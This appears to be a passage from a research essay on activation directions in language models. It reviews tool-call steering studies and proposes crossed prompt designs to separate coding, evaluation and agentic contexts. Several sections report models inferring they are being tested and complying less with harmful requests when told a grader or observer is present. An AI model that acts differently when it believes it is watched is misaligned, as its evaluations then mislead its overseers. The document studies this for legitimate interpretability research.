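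The direction from the 16 pairs had one apparent success, an AUROC of 0.931 on the reasoning benchmark BBH. But every BBH prompt in the experiment began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol better, with an AUROC of 0.973. The training may have moved the relevant information from its place in the original model, which would make it harder for any probe built on that model to find. Even so, in the one setting where researchers have an independent label for each prompt, the contrastive directions mostly fail to recover it.

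The component shared by Noël's 36 directions may be a better starting point for a study of coding than any single direction. It accounts for 27.3% of their variance and persists when the wording changes on both sides of the contrast. No one has yet shown that it represents evaluation. Judging by the examples Noël prints, it could also reflect scrutiny by other people, or the difference between text that says there are graders and text that says there are none. Coding tasks add another difficulty because these directions respond readily to lettered options, which a bug report from a real repository doesn't have.

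## What does an agentic or tool-use direction respond to?

Removing the agentic component from a coding contrast requires a vector for acting as an agent, and nobody has established one. The published directions mark narrower properties, and the best studied marks whether the model is about to call a tool. In the main model studied, that direction was built from coding prompts alone, so it also offers a test of whether a vector found in coding data has to be about coding.

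### Five parts of an agentic context

A tool call, such as a shell command in the DeepChem episode, is text in a fixed format, usually a tool's name and some arguments. An agentic episode contains more than tool calls, and at least five of its parts can vary separately.

| Part | In the DeepChem episode | A prompt that changes mainly this part |
|---|---|---|
| Tools described in the prompt | Shell, editor, search and submit commands | The same request without the tool list |
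| Required call format | One command per turn in a fixed layout | The same tools without the format instructions |
| Readiness to call a tool now | High at every step | The same tools with a request for discussion only |
| History of calls and results | The output of every earlier command | The same request on the first turn |
| Permission to act without asking | The word "autonomous" in the system prompt | The same tools with an instruction to confirm each action |

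Listing a tool in the prompt can change activations before the model uses it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary conversation, conversation with a tool listed in the prompt, and an explicit request for a tool action. It measures the average activation along a refusal direction in each condition, then rescales the results so that conversation scores 0 and the tool action scores 1. The middle condition's score is the share of the shift that occurs when a tool is only listed, and activations had already shifted in that condition. The prompt's format also matters. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) applied a refusal direction from chatbot-style prompts to agent-style ones, where it separated harmful from harmless requests less well.

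### A contrast of one verb

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, isolated the third part, readiness to call a tool. They mainly used Qwen3-8B in a mode that skips written reasoning, so the first output token shows the decision. That token is either a special marker that opens a tool call or the start of an ordinary reply.

Each prompt described one tool, which writes a file, and the format for calling it. A typical request told the model to save a function body in a file called solve.py and gave the function's definition and examples. In the paired prompt, "Save" became "Explore" and everything else stayed the same. One prompt in each pair used an execution verb (add, build, complete, save or write) and the other used an analysis verb (discuss, explore, inspect, review or study). The tasks came from four programming benchmarks and covered Python,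 Java and C++. Gong and colleagues kept 500 pairs in which the model called the tool when given the execution verb and replied in text when given the analysis verb. They used 300 pairs for analysis and held out 200 for testing.

To find where the verb affects the decision, they used activation patching. They ran both prompts, copied the activation at one layer and token from the execution run into the analysis run, and let the model continue from there. In early layers, copying the activation at the verb changed the decision. In later layers, the decision changed when they copied the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its first output. At layer 24 of 36, copying only the last token's activation made the model open a tool call on all 200 held-out analysis prompts.

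They then averaged the differences at that layer and token over the 300 training pairs:

μ = (1/300) · Σ [h(execution prompt i) − h(analysis prompt i)].

Adding the tool-call vector μ to the activations of held-out analysis prompts raised the share on which the model opened a tool call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from execution prompts lowered the share from 100% to 0%. The call marker's logit (the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability) was normally 7.17 higher on execution prompts than on analysis prompts. Adding μ raised the logit by 7.39 and subtracting μ lowered it by 7.48, so the vector at its natural size reproduced the whole gap in both directions.

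In a separate test at layer 24, adding a random vector of the same length as μ made the model open a tool call on 18.7% of analysis prompts, and subtracting one stopped calls on 2.3% of execution prompts. Some decisions were evidently so close to the threshold that a random vector could change them, but most of μ's effect comes from its direction.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether this one coordinate determines whether the model calls a tool. On analysis prompts, they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process each token separately) in layers 20 to 23 with those from the paired execution prompts. This raised the call rate from 3.0% to 95.0%. The rate fell to 0.0% when they reset only the component along μ to its original value, but was 99.5% when they reset everything else instead.

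### Transfer to other tasks

Gong and colleagues also applied the coding-derived vector to web search, SQL queries and sending email. Each domain had 100 held-out pairs with its own tool and verbs, such as "retrieve" or "dispatch", in the same kind of prompt as before. They kept the vector's direction but rescaled its length to match the difference between calls and replies in separate training pairs from the new domain. In all three domains, adding the vector switched 100% of first tokens from text to a call, and subtracting it switched 100% from a call to text. Random vectors of the same length switched none.

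Gong and colleagues also ran a harder test on conversations from τ²-Bench Telecom, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service problems over many turns. The prompts had 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, 16 to 43 available tools and a history of earlier calls. Using μ at its original length, they suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would otherwise have made and turned 70.0% of its text replies into calls, compared with 1.5% and 0.0% for random vectors. The effect of μ clearly transfers to these conversations, but incompletely, especially for suppression.

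They also wrote requests that imply a need for a tool without telling the model to do anything, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Subtracting μ stopped 93.1% of 160 tool calls. Subtracting μ scaled to 1.5 times its original length stopped all of them, while subtracting a random vector of that length stopped 16.2%.

The results vary across the other six models. In IBM's Granite-3.3-8B, the average switching rate for web, SQL and email was 43.0%. In Qwen3.5-9B, a random vector at one and a half times the length of μ stopped 73.8% of calls on the requests without action verbs, so the 100% rate for μ is less impressive there. The vectors for Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B came from customer-service conversations, so their results can't be used to judge transfer from coding. In the other four models, the coding-derived vectors suppressed 61.3–97.0% of calls in multi-turn trajectories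 and turned 45.0–83.0% of text replies into calls.

### What sets the default to call?

In Gong and colleagues' experiments, the scaffold (the text around the request) consisted of role instructions, a schema describing the tool, and a template showing how to write a call. They removed these parts in different combinations and measured the average probability that Qwen3-8B would start a tool call. They tested neutral verbs such as "Handle" and "Process" as well as analysis verbs.

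| Scaffold | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, schema and template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Role and template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Role, filler text as long as the schema, and template | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Role and schema, no template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

With the template alone, the model almost always opened a tool call, even though the prompt described no tool it could use, and it almost never did so without the template. The template displays the marker that opens a call, so this is unsurprising, but it means a high call probability can reflect formatting instructions rather than an opportunity to act.

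Including the schema made the decision depend more on the request, widening the gap between neutral and analysis verbs from 0.541 to 0.845. Filler of the same length widened the gap only to 0.576, so most of the schema's effect came from its content.

The default also requires a task. With the full scaffold, empty turns, greetings and unrelated questions never led to a call. A programming task with no verb led to a call 32.3% of the time, and adding a neutral verb raised the rate to 86.7%.

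Analysis verbs seem to work mainly by suppressing this default. Gong and colleagues decomposed the outputs of the feed-forward blocks into 655,360 features, each of which adds a fixed direction to the residual stream when active. Features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference along μ as those more active on execution prompts. One feature in the first group promotes words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing". Switching off the five strongest suppressing features raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off random features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. μ is therefore largely a signal that no tool is needed, with its sign reversed.

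### What the contrast cancels

Both prompts in a pair contain the same programming task, so the coding effect c from the first section's equation drops out when one activation is subtracted from the other. Any effect of the tasks' benchmark origin drops out as well, along with the role instructions, the tool schema and the call template. This leaves

μ = r + w,

where r is the effect of being ready to call a tool and w is any other effect of asking the model to write rather than discuss.

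A vector found using only coding prompts therefore may not be about coding. The researcher's choice of contrast determines what the vector can contain, and its effect on tool calls transfers to email, so that effect does not depend on a coding task. This conclusion applies only to contrasts of this kind. A contrast between coding and chat does not cancel c, and Gong and colleagues' results do not show how much of that contrast comes from readiness to call tools.

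Discussing a function is less of a coding task than writing one, so the cancellation may be incomplete, and w may include a difference between producing code and talking about it. Another of their experiments suggests a way to remove w. They combined the verbs "Write" and "Review" with two tools, one that writes a file and one that submits a review, and measured how often Qwen3-8B made a tool call.

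| | File-writing tool | Review-submission tool |
|---|---|---|
| "Write" | 100.0% | 34.0% |
| "Review" | 4.0% | 100.0% |

Let r be the difference in readiness to call the tool and w the difference between the verbs "Write" and "Review". With the file-writing tool, subtracting the "Review" activation from the "Write" activation gives r + w. With the review tool, subtracting "Write" from "Review" gives r − w. The average of the two is r if the effects add and readiness differs by the same amount with both tools. Gong and colleagues report only call rates for this design, but their results show that verbs such as "review" lead to a text reply only when the available tool does not perform the requested action.

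Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the verb switched the decision, so the 100% figures describe prompts where the wording was decisive. The results on requests without action verbs and on multi-turn trajectories partly address this limitation. The experiments also measure only whether the model opens a tool call, which it can do without choosing the right tool, writing valid arguments or pursuing a goal over many steps. The main experiments omit the written reasoning that many agents produce before acting, so the decision may form at a different point in those agents.

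### Is there one direction for calling any tool?

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, reached a similar result from different data. They gave models a search tool, a calculator and a Python tool, and a few thousand questions on obscure facts, arithmetic, and sorting words or working out dates. They ranked the questions by the probability of the call marker, then subtracted the mean activation for the lowest-ranked group from the mean activation for the highest-ranked group.

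Adding twice this vector raised the tool-call rate to 100% in four of five models and from 7% to 82% in Qwen3-4B. Subtracting twice the vector lowered the rate to zero in all five. The vector also suppressed calls to six tools that were absent when it was built, including email and weather. For five of the six, it had a stronger effect than a vector built for that tool. It mostly didn't change which tool the model chose. In Qwen3-4B, 90–100% of the additional calls for each type of question still went to the appropriate tool.

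Ablating this direction raised the call rate from 5% to 11% in Qwen3-4B and from 37% to 90% in Gemma-4-E4B. The average activation had a negative component along the direction, so setting it to zero moved the model towards calling tools. Removing a tool-use direction therefore does not necessarily make a model neutral between calling a tool and not calling one.

Two other studies found less in common between tools. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built separate vectors for code, mathematics, search and translation by comparing prompts that needed a tool with prompts that didn't. The code vector had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the mathematics vector, 0.37 with search and 0.42 with translation. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) also built separate vectors for running code, searching and asking the user, and reported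 little overlap between the features involved.

Differences in method may explain much of this. Wang and colleagues' two groups of prompts differ in content as well as in whether they need a tool, so each vector may include the subject matter of its domain. Their tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B support this reading. With a global vector built from all the domains together, the model made 39.6% of the necessary tool calls, up from 11.5%. With the domain vectors alone, it made only 12.5%. Most of the increase apparently came from the component that the domains share.

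Transfer can also succeed when cosines are moderate, because a vector can change a decision if enough of it points in the right direction. Gong and colleagues report switching rates across domains rather than cosines. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, is also one of the five that Chen's group steered, so the two vectors would be easy to compare directly, but neither paper reports a comparison.

### Needing a tool, calling it and choosing it

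A model's readiness to call a tool is distinct from its information about whether the tool would help. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, labelled a tool as necessary for a question if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. They then gave four models access to a tool and trained one probe to predict this label and another to predict whether the model would call the tool. The two probe directions were nearly perpendicular in late layers at the last token of the question. The models' calls also disagreed with the necessity labels on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8–41.8% of factual ones.

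The strength of the necessity signal depends on the test. Wang and colleagues' probes separated prompts that needed tools from those that didn't with an AUROC above 0.99. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built tasks with easy, medium and hard versions and obtained AUROCs of 0.89–0.96 across six models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested probes at individual steps of agent trajectories, where they were right about 75% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma. Accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but near-perfect separation on selected prompts doesn't guarantee reliable prediction during an agent's work. Difficulty also confounds coding research, because harder programming tasks will tend to score higher on necessity whether or not the model has tools.

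Activations that distinguish one tool from another may largely reflect what the request is about. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged activations from two or three requests for each tool and steered with the difference between two tools' averages. In eight models, this changed the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of held-out pairs. However, a separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well as the model's activations did.

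Topic explains only part of why steering between tools works. On a set of airline tasks, where all the tools concern the same subject, steering still succeeded in 52% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and 44% for Qwen 3 4B. Even so, a vector for choosing a Python tool over an email tool would probably have a large coding component, so subtracting it from a coding contrast could remove what the researcher wants to keep.

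### No general agentic direction

The vector for asking the user comes closest to the fifth part of the agentic context, permission to act without asking. In the heading-specific experiments, Chen and colleagues had models label each step as reasoning, code, search, a question to the user or a final answer. They computed the vector at the symbol that begins each label and used it to discourage questions. On tasks where the user had left out important details, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average number of tool calls, including questions to the user, from 3.77 to 1.32, and the model recovered fewer of the missing details.

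However, asking less often is different from having permission to act alone, because a model with full permission may still ask for a missing date or file name. To study permission, a researcher could keep the task and tools fixed and change only whether the instructions require approval before each action. History also needs its own contrast, because the multi-turn tests show that a call vector still works after a long history but do not identify what the history adds to the activations.

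*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) surveys earlier steering methods and notes that they test either a two-way choice, such as whether to call a tool, or a swap between two chosen tools. The newer studies of call rates also steer individual decisions. A general agentic direction would have to respond to several of the five parts, across different tools and tasks, and no published study has shown one that does. If models represent the parts separately, there may be no such direction.

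For research on coding, the most useful missing measurement is the cosine between the tool-call vector and a coding-versus-chat direction in the same model, at the same layer and token. Its square would give the share of the coding direction's squared length that lies along the tool-call vector. The choice of token matters because an agent is about to call a tool at the end of almost every prompt in a coding episode, so a direction computed there will probably include more readiness to call than one averaged over the whole text. Even if the cosine were low, the coding direction could still reflect other parts of the agentic context, such as the tool list and call template. These cancel within Gong and colleagues' pairs but remain in a contrast between coding episodes and ordinary chat.

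## How can crossed prompts separate the three contexts?

A researcher can separate coding, evaluation and agency by varying them independently, without a ready-made vector for any of them. The usual contrast compares prompts with all three contexts to prompts with none. A factorial design adds the six combinations in between, so every coding prompt has a non-coding counterpart with the same scoring and the same tools. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's cancels whatever the two activations share.

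Such designs are standard in the social sciences, and some researchers already use them on language models. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) examines why a model judges the same moral dilemma differently in English and Chinese. Ordinary tests use one language for both the dilemma and the model's reasoning, so either could cause the difference. Adding mismatched conditions, such as an English dilemma with Chinese reasoning, lets researchers measure each effect separately. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method on activations, computing the difference between two instructions separately for prompts whose correct answer is "true" and prompts whose correct answer is "false", then averaging the two differences.

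No published study appears to have crossed coding, evaluation and agentic contexts, so the eight-cell design is still a proposal. The closest study is Devbunova's, which crosses context with format. Researchers have tested many of the design's parts separately.

### Eight prompts for one pair of tasks

The coding task and its non-coding counterpart should differ only in programming, as far as possible. Suppose a company compares its invoices with the payments it has received. In the coding task, a function that should return only unpaid invoices also returns some paid ones, and the model has to correct the function. In the non-coding task, a clerk's list of unpaid invoices has the same fault, and the model has to correct the list using the records. A program can check either answer, and an agent can do either task with the same two tools, one for reading files and one for writing them.

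The prompts in this table are illustrations and don't come from a study. The three digits show whether coding, scoring and tools are present (1) or absent (0).

| Cell | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| 111 | "A checker will mark your answer right or wrong. Save it with write_file. Correct this function so that it returns only unpaid invoices." |
| 110 | "A checker will mark your answer right or wrong. Write it in your reply. Correct this function so that it returns only unpaid invoices." |
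| 101 | "The accounts office will use your answer this month. Save it with write_file. Correct this function so that it returns only unpaid invoices." |
| 100 | "The accounts office will use your answer this month. Write it in your reply. Correct this function so that it returns only unpaid invoices." |
| 011 | "A checker will mark your answer right or wrong. Save it with write_file. Correct this list so that it shows only unpaid invoices." |
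| 010 | "A checker will mark your answer right or wrong. Write it in your reply. Correct this list so that it shows only unpaid invoices." |
| 001 | "The accounts office will use your answer this month. Save it with write_file. Correct this list so that it shows only unpaid invoices." |
| 000 | "The accounts office will use your answer this month. Write it in your reply. Correct this list so that it shows only unpaid invoices." |

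The function, or the list with its records, follows each prompt, and all eight end with the same words, such as "Please begin." In the tool cells, the system prompt also describes the two tools and the format for calling them.

The scoring and tool sentences come before the task because an activation at one token can reflect only the text up to that token. In this position, they can affect how the model processes the task. Prompts in all eight cells end with the same words, which provide a common place to measure activations. The unscored prompts name another use for the answer, because saying that nobody will grade it would also bring up grading.

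### Seven contrasts

Let m(110) be the average activation in cell 110, and likewise for the other seven cells. The eight averages yield seven contrasts. Each contrast is the sum of the averages marked + minus the sum of those marked −, divided by the number in the last row.

| Cell | Coding | Evaluation | Agentic | Coding × evaluation | Coding × agentic | Evaluation × agentic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
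| 111 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 110 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 101 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 100 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 011 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 010 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 001 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 000 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| Divide by | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The coding column, for example, gives

coding effect = ¼ · [m(111) + m(110) + m(101) + m(100) − m(011) − m(010) − m(001) − m(000)].

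The first three contrasts are main effects, each averaged over the other two factors. The coding × agentic contrast is the coding effect with tools minus the coding effect without them, averaged over scored and unscored prompts. The other two-way contrasts have the same form. The three-way contrast is how much the coding × agentic interaction changes when the answer will be scored.

In the invented example from before, the coding, evaluation and agentic effects have sizes 1, 2 and 2 along perpendicular axes. The four coding cells average (1, 1, 1), because half of them are scored and half have tools. The four non-coding cells average (0, 1, 1) for the same reason. Subtracting the averages gives (1, 0, 0), which is the coding effect alone, whereas the usual contrast m(111) − m(000) gave (1, 2, 2). If the three effects overlapped instead of being perpendicular, subtracting the averages would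 still give the whole coding vector c, including any part of it that lies along the evaluation or agentic vector.

Now suppose that programming through tools adds a vector of length 0.5, perpendicular to the other three. Only cells 111 and 101 contain it. The coding contrast becomes (1, 0, 0, 0.25), about 14 degrees from the coding axis, and the coding × agentic contrast equals the added vector, (0, 0, 0, 0.5). The coding effect is (1, 0, 0, 0) without tools and (1, 0, 0, 0.5) with them. A researcher should report both effects, because the coding contrast is their average and does not describe any actual prompt.

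In the extreme case, coding has no effect without tools and only the added vector remains. Neither a casual programming question nor correcting the list through the same tools would then produce the effect, so it couldn't be attributed to coding or agency alone. The main effect would still be 0.25, which looks like a weak general effect of coding. An effect confined to coding with tools would matter a great deal in practice, because much reinforcement learning on software and most work by deployed coding agents happens under those conditions. A developer would need to test the model on agentic programming, because testing it on programming questions in a chat window or as an agent that books travel would miss the effect.

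Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. If the eight cell averages have independent errors with the same variance v along some axis, the contrasts have these variances:

- main effect: 8v/16 = v/2
- two-way interaction: 8v/4 = 2v
- three-way interaction: 8v

The standard errors of a main effect, a two-way interaction and a three-way interaction are in the ratio 1:2:4. Detecting a two-way interaction as reliably as a main effect of the same size therefore takes four times as many prompts, and detecting a three-way interaction takes sixteen times as many. Failing to find an interaction in a small experiment is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

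### What else changes with the coding task?

Crossing the three contexts cannot separate coding from a property that always appears with it. The function contains brackets, indentation and variable names, and the list doesn't, so the coding contrast measures s + p, where s is the effect of having code in the prompt and p is the effect of the task being a programming task. Two more prompts separate s from p.

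| | Function in the prompt | No function in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | "Correct this function so that it returns only unpaid invoices." | "Why might a program that matches payments by customer name list a paid invoice as unpaid?" |
| Not programming | "This page was in a box of old letters. List the customers it names." | "Correct this list so that it shows only unpaid invoices." |

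The page from the box contains the same function, with customer names in its comments. If it scores as high on the coding direction as the real coding task, and the question about the program scores near zero, the direction detects code as text. The reverse pattern would indicate that the direction detects programming as a subject or activity. Like the other prompts, these two should appear with and without scoring and tools.

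The question about the program carries a further risk, because programming vocabulary alone can lead a model to call a tool. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) tested a model with 600 million parameters on 72 prompts that required no tool. The model answered without a call on 35.4% of the prompts about unrelated topics, but on only 8.7% of the conceptual questions that mentioned a shell command or a catalogued security flaw. Larger models probably make fewer unnecessary calls, but a researcher should still compare call rates across the four prompts before attributing a difference to programming.

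Length is easier to control. The researcher can add records to the list until both tasks have the same number of tokens. The tool descriptions make the tool cells longer, so the text-only cells can include an equally long passage about something irrelevant, such as the office's filing rules. To match the layout, the researcher can put the records inside the same code-block markers as the function, with a similar number of lines. The form of the answer matters too, because at the end of a prompt the model is already preparing its first output token. Instructing it to begin every answer with the same word removes at least the difference in that token.

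Researchers must measure difficulty separately for each model. They can run every task ten times in its unscored, text-only form, then pair each function with a list that the model corrects equally often. People's impressions of difficulty are a poor substitute, because models do well on some tasks that people find tedious and poorly on some that people find easy.

### When the model infers a test anyway

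A model told that its answer is for the accounts office may not treat it that way. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) combined programming questions with paragraphs written in the style of either AI researchers or ordinary users, then asked models whether each interaction was real or an evaluation. Even when the system prompt described the interaction as regular usage and "not a test or benchmark", the models classified 15–55% of the interactions as evaluations. An empty system prompt gave similar or higher rates.

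Models classified more prompts as evaluations when they reasoned in writing. Of 240 prompts with the same kind of deployment statement, the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B classified 42.5% as evaluations, compared with 11.7% for the version that answers directly. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 78.2% and 50.0%. Models were especially likely to classify a prompt as an evaluation if it listed every relevant consideration in one dense paragraph, whereas people with a real problem tend to describe one difficulty at a time.

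Inferred tests weaken the evaluation contrast, and they can contaminate the coding contrast as well. Suppose that the model infers a test in 90% of scored prompts of both kinds, but also in 50% of unscored coding prompts and 20% of unscored list prompts. Averaged over the scoring factor, that is 70% of coding prompts and 55% of the others. If an inferred test has the same effect of size 2 as an announced one, the results are:

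- The coding contrast gains 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 along the evaluation axis and becomes (1, 0.3, 0).
- The evaluation contrast shrinks from 2 to 1.1, because the scoring sentence changes the model's inference in only 55% of cases on average.
- A coding × evaluation interaction of −0.6 appears, although the underlying effects simply add.

Inferred testing doesn't confound the coding contrast if the model infers a test equally often in the coding and non-coding cells, even if the rate is well above zero. A researcher can therefore measure the rate for many task pairs and keep those that match. Prompts in some cells may also look unnatural, such as a routine office request with an elaborate tool description. People who don't know the purpose of the study can rate how plausible each prompt is, and the researcher can rewrite the tasks until the ratings are similar in all eight cells. Real user requests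 would be even better for the unscored cells, provided that the scored cells use the same requests.

Telling a model that the situation is real can itself change how the model responds. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests with no framing, 12.2% when told the situation was real, and 13.2% when told a grader would assess the response. Comparing only the last two conditions would suggest that grading hardly matters, because they differ by one percentage point. But both statements lowered compliance by about five points compared with no framing. The scoring factor should therefore have a third level, in which the prompt doesn't say what will happen to the answer.

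Being observed is also different from being scored. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares several notes with a deployment note, in four models and six languages. A note announcing a scored safety evaluation shifted behaviour on harmful prompts by 13.8 points, while a note that responses were logged to improve the service shifted it by 2.5. Adding a logging condition to the crossed prompts would show how much of the evaluation effect comes from observation alone.

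The kind of test also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between reasoning in which the model thinks someone is testing its ability and reasoning in which it thinks someone is testing its limits. On a set of safety prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Coding environments score ability, so the crossed prompts should describe a test of ability. An evaluation vector built from safety-test framings might instead cancel the model's belief that someone is testing its limits.

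Tools may change how readily a model suspects a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) placed hints about preferences either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Across 15 models, the written reasoning treated the interaction as an evaluation in 2.7% of cases when the hint was in the user's message and 0.9% when it was in the tool's output. The rates are low and the hints did not mention scoring, so the result is only a reason to measure suspicion separately in the tool cells.

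### Checking that each factor changed what it should

The simplest check on the scoring factor is to ask the model whether the interaction was an evaluation, using Baek and colleagues' question. The researcher can add this question to a separate copy of each prompt after recording the activations. Asking brings up testing in every cell, so the relevant result is the difference between cells. Unprompted remarks about being evaluated in the model's reasoning provide a second check. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes adding one sentence to each request, stating that it was part of a model evaluation. For almost all models, this increased such remarks and reduced the bias under study.

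A model's answers about whether a prompt is a test can depend on the prompt's format, as probe results do. Nayan and colleagues asked 32 models to classify the prompts in Devbunova's grid. Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on the grid, where the best model reached 0.622. In the eight-cell design, a scored prompt and its unscored partner have the same format, so any difference in the answers must come from the scoring sentence.

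Nayan and colleagues also rewrote prompts from the SAD data set, and Gemma's accuracy at recognising tests fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. Probes on the activations still separated the rewritten prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The activations may hold information that the answers don't show, or the probes may have used whatever wording survived the rewrite, since the two halves of SAD are easy to tell apart by their words alone.

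The researcher should record the number of tool calls in every agentic cell, because a model may not use the tools it has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark task that seemed perfect on paper, but on which an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Labeling episodes by tool availability would have counted this one as tool use. However, discarding episodes without calls can introduce a new bias. If the model calls tools on most coding tasks but only on the hardest list tasks, the remaining coding and list episodes will differ in difficulty. It's safer to run a pilot to find task pairs in which both tasks lead to tool calls, and then keep every episode from those pairs.

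Activations recorded after the first tool call also reflect what the tool returned. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) controls for this with a placebo, a set of tools that looks the same to the model but returns different content. The models, prompts and random seeds were the same, so the gain in accuracy could be attributed to the information rather than to the presence of the tools. For an agentic direction measured in the middle of an episode, a placebo would likewise separate the effect of the returned information from the effect of having tools.

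It also helps to know how large an effect the procedure produces when nothing has changed. Nayan and colleagues ran byte-identical harmless prompts as if they belonged to different conditions, and the measured rates differed by 0.0014 on average and by at most 0.0083. For activations, the researcher can shuffle the eight labels within each set of matched prompts and recompute all seven contrasts. A real contrast should be clearly longer than the shuffled ones and clearly better at separating new prompts.

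### Many framings, and tasks the direction has not seen

One scoring sentence and one tool description would give a result about those two texts. Noël's analysis suggests at least nine or ten framings for comparing models, and they should surround the same tasks so that differences in wording don't become differences in content. With 40 task pairs, ten scored and ten unscored sentences, and five versions each of the tool and text-only instructions, the full crossing has

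80 tasks × 20 sentences × 10 instructions = 16,000 prompts,

or 2,000 in each cell. The model only has to read each prompt once, without writing an answer, so this is a modest computation for an open-weight model.

The 16,000 prompts are not independent, because every sentence and every task recurs many times. Noël's reliability estimate fell from 0.629 to 0.257 when the analysis accounted for framings shared among the 36 pairs, instead of treating the pairs as independent. Error bars for the eight-cell design should therefore come from resampling whole tasks and whole framings.

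The coding tasks also need variety. If they all involved writing a function about invoices, the contrast could encode that exercise or its source benchmark. A better set would include coding tasks such as debugging, database queries and writing a program from a description, and non-coding tasks such as reconciling records, planning timetables and balancing chemical equations. The researcher should compute the direction from some of these and test it on kinds of task and framing that were left out entirely. *Representation Without Control* (2026) provides a useful example. Its main direction comes from 756 matched pairs of prompts, and the tests of that fixed direction include 40 further pairs written by a different language model.

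The test should include a separate AUROC for each combination of scoring and tools. A coding direction should rank coding prompts above non-coding ones both among scored prompts with tools and among unscored prompts without tools. A single overall AUROC could hide failures on the kinds of prompts that the usual contrast misclassifies, such as a scored travel-booking task that uses tools.

### Before and after reinforcement learning on code

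The eight cells can show that a model represents coding separately, but not that reinforcement learning caused this. Models read a lot of code in pretraining, so a coding effect probably exists before reinforcement learning begins. To find out what reinforcement learning added, the researcher treats it as a fourth factor and measures the coding effect in the same model before and after it.

The change would still include any effects of scored training that don't depend on the subject. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed a small Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics. The main change was in features for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas, and it was largest in late layers. The share of answers in the required wrapper rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, while accuracy measured without regard to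 the wrapper changed much less. If the tasks had been programming problems, a researcher could easily have mistaken the same kind of change for a coding mode.

Scored training can also change how the model responds to tests. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* tracked how often a 32-billion-parameter model remarked on being evaluated as its reinforcement learning progressed. The frequency increased by about 1.5 times on average across five safety benchmarks. The training covered several subjects, so coding may not have caused the increase.

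A second model that starts from the same checkpoint and receives the same amount of scored training on a non-coding task provides the control. If c_before, c_code and c_control are the coding contrasts in the three models, the change specific to coding is

(c_code − c_before) − (c_control − c_before) = c_code − c_control.

The starting value cancels, so the two trained models are enough to compute the difference. Interpreting it still requires the starting value.

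| Coding effect after code training | After control training | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Grows | Unchanged | Training on code strengthened something specific to coding or to its answer format |
| Grows | Grows equally | Scored training strengthened the coding effect, whatever the subject |
| Unchanged | Shrinks | The control training caused the difference |
| Grows only with tools | Unchanged | Training on code strengthened a representation of agentic coding |
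| Grows only when scored | Unchanged | The model learned to represent graded coding in particular |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither kind of training changed how coding differs from the other tasks at this layer |

Even with the last outcome, training on code may have had an effect. It may have changed coding and non-coding activations by the same amount, in which case the coding contrast would cancel the change. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) gives behavioural evidence that the effects of such training spread. It found that a base model trained on code carried the rigid format of code over to other tasks, which made its answers harder to extract. Comparing the average of all eight cells before and after training would reveal a general shift.

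Suitable models already exist. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes separate runs of reinforcement learning from one base model on mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and one run on a mixture. A mathematics answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, while a program is rewarded for passing test cases. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the variety of outputs from six of the resulting 7-billion-parameter models, including models from longer runs on mathematics and on code. Nobody appears to have examined these models' activations using a crossed set of prompts.

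These runs reward single written answers, so they cannot reveal a mode that develops only when a model works through tools. They also used a different prompt template for each subject, so the code-trained model may respond to its template rather than to code. The eight cells should therefore use a neutral template that none of the runs included. The models were also not given the usual training on conversations and example answers, so they may not follow the tool instructions well.

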